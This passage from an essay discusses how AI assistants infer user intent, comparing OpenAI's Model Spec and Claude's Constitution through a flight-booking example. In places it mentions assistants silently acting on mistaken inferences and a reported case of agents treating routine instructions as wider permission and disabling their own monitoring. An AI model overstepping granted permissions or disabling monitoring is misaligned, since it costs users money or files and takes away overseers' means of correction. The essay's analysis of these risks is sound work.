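OpenAI's latest guidance to its models has a new section, "consider context carefully", on how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). As Zvi Mowshowitz summarises it in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), a model should adjust to what it knows about a user without generalising too far, overriding the details of the current request or giving away private information. It should use what it knows silently or naturally when it can.

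When an assistant doesn't mention what it has inferred, conversation is smoother, and a user's old illness doesn't come up in front of a colleague. But the user is also less likely to notice a mistaken inference. Suppose the traveller once avoided an overnight wait because she had a baby with her, and the assistant has filtered out such flights ever since without telling her. She pays £40 more each time and sees nothing wrong. If the assistant said "I left out flights with an overnight wait, as last time", she could correct it. The extra line seems well worth the clutter when an inference costs the user money or hides options from her.

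### The words or the inferred wish

Anyone who uses these methods assumes that the assistant should try to find out what its user wants beyond what she said. Some people think it should do so as little as possible. If a system follows instructions to the letter, its users can predict it, learn from their mistakes and tell when it has malfunctioned. With an ordinary thermostat, a family that comes home to a cold house can look at the schedule and see that it is set for seven. If the thermostat had guessed what they wanted, they would have to work out what it had guessed and why.

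Users can't write down everything they want, so an assistant that obeys them literally can do things they don't want. OpenAI (2025) gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files, which the words allow but hardly anyone would want. The company advised that the assistant should work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate.

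The two companies whose models appear most often in these studies have published long descriptions of how they want the models to behave, and both reject the extremes of literal obedience and free interpretation. OpenAI revised its description, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgement where their instructions run out, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, a model that follows instructions only literally fails in the cases its users did not anticipate, which is where they need it most, while a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own.

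OpenAI says the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to reconsider, and then give them that information or chance. In its example, the model can point out that the user might later regret sending an angry email. But the model must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. In the flight example, the assistant may ask, "This one means a night in Madrid, is that all right?", but it may not book the more expensive ticket just because it expects her to eventually agree to it.

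*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) similarly says that Anthropic's model Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A person who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one would be too literal. A person who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want new content, so rewriting the argument would be too liberal. Claude should also consider the goal behind a request and standards the user would not think to mention, such as staying in the same programming language. It should ask when a request is truly ambiguous, and avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants.

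One of their examples shows the difference between knowing about a wish and acting on it. Someone who asks Claude to fix a bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but need not fix them. Mentioning them takes one sentence, and the user can then ask for the other fixes. If Claude has misjudged the user's wider goal, perhaps because a colleague is already working on those bugs, nobody has to undo anything.

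The Model Spec and the constitution differ more in style than in how an assistant following them would handle the flight. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as based on rules of action and the constitution as based on character and virtue, and thinks the October revision widened the contrast. He also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that several considerations already settle, so they teach little about hard cases. The flight is a fair test of this complaint. Both companies would presumably want the assistant to mention a 30% chance of an unwanted night in Madrid. At 7%, the documents give no clear answer, and the right one depends on how much the user dislikes interruptions.

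Both companies also acknowledge that their models don't always behave as described. OpenAI writes that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports, and Askell and colleagues say much the same of Claude. The documents are evidence of what the developers intend. Finding out how often an assistant asks when it should requires studies of real sessions, such as the one in which Claude Code rarely asked for clarification.

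Some critics object to the aim itself. In a LessWrong discussion of *Claude's new constitution*, one commenter calls Anthropic's plan wildly optimistic about teaching a system human values. The commenter argues that if developers give a system complicated goals, they can no longer treat its failure to cooperate as a clear sign that something is wrong. The commenter is worried about powerful systems that resist control, but the argument also applies to small tasks. If an assistant that follows instructions literally books a flight nobody asked for, its user knows that it is broken. She can't be sure of this if the assistant also infers her wishes, because it may instead have guessed badly or picked up on something she missed.

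Askell and colleagues partly agree. They grant that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but they prefer judgement because rules followed rigidly can fail in situations nobody foresaw. They would keep firm rules for cases where mistakes are severe. The disagreement is then about how often each problem arises. For everyday requests, the evidence favours some inference, because users leave out so much that an assistant that never guessed would be close to useless. The commenter's argument is much stronger for decisions about oversight and control, where a wrong guess could disable the means of correcting it.

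Another objection is that the formula assumes a fixed u exists before the user speaks, when there may be no settled wish to infer. A traveller who has never spent a night in an airport may decide what she thinks of it only when she reads the question. An accurate answer is then one she would stand by afterwards, and the wording of the question may help determine it. Both companies appeal to what a person would endorse on reflection, which is a sensible standard, but a confident assistant could use it to justify almost anything. OpenAI insists that a prediction is not a decision, which guards against this if the assistant checks with the user.

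Inference is most dangerous when it widens what the assistant may do. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents running on its models had read routine instructions as wider permission than anyone had given them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A wrongly inferred limit leaves the user with a needless question or a slightly worse ticket, but after a wrongly inferred permission, her money may be gone or her files deleted before she hears about it. This difference suggests that an assistant should treat the two kinds of inference differently when deciding whether to ask. Askell and colleagues similarly want Claude to be warier of instructions that unlock new behaviour than of those that ask for more caution.

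When a user asks for the "cheapest flight" to Lisbon, an assistant can reasonably infer that she wants to land in Lisbon and not at an airport two hours away, because that only narrows the choice among tickets she has asked it to buy. If the flight includes a night in Madrid, the assistant shouldn't book a hotel with her saved card, however likely she is to need one. It can find a room, tell her the price and let her decide.
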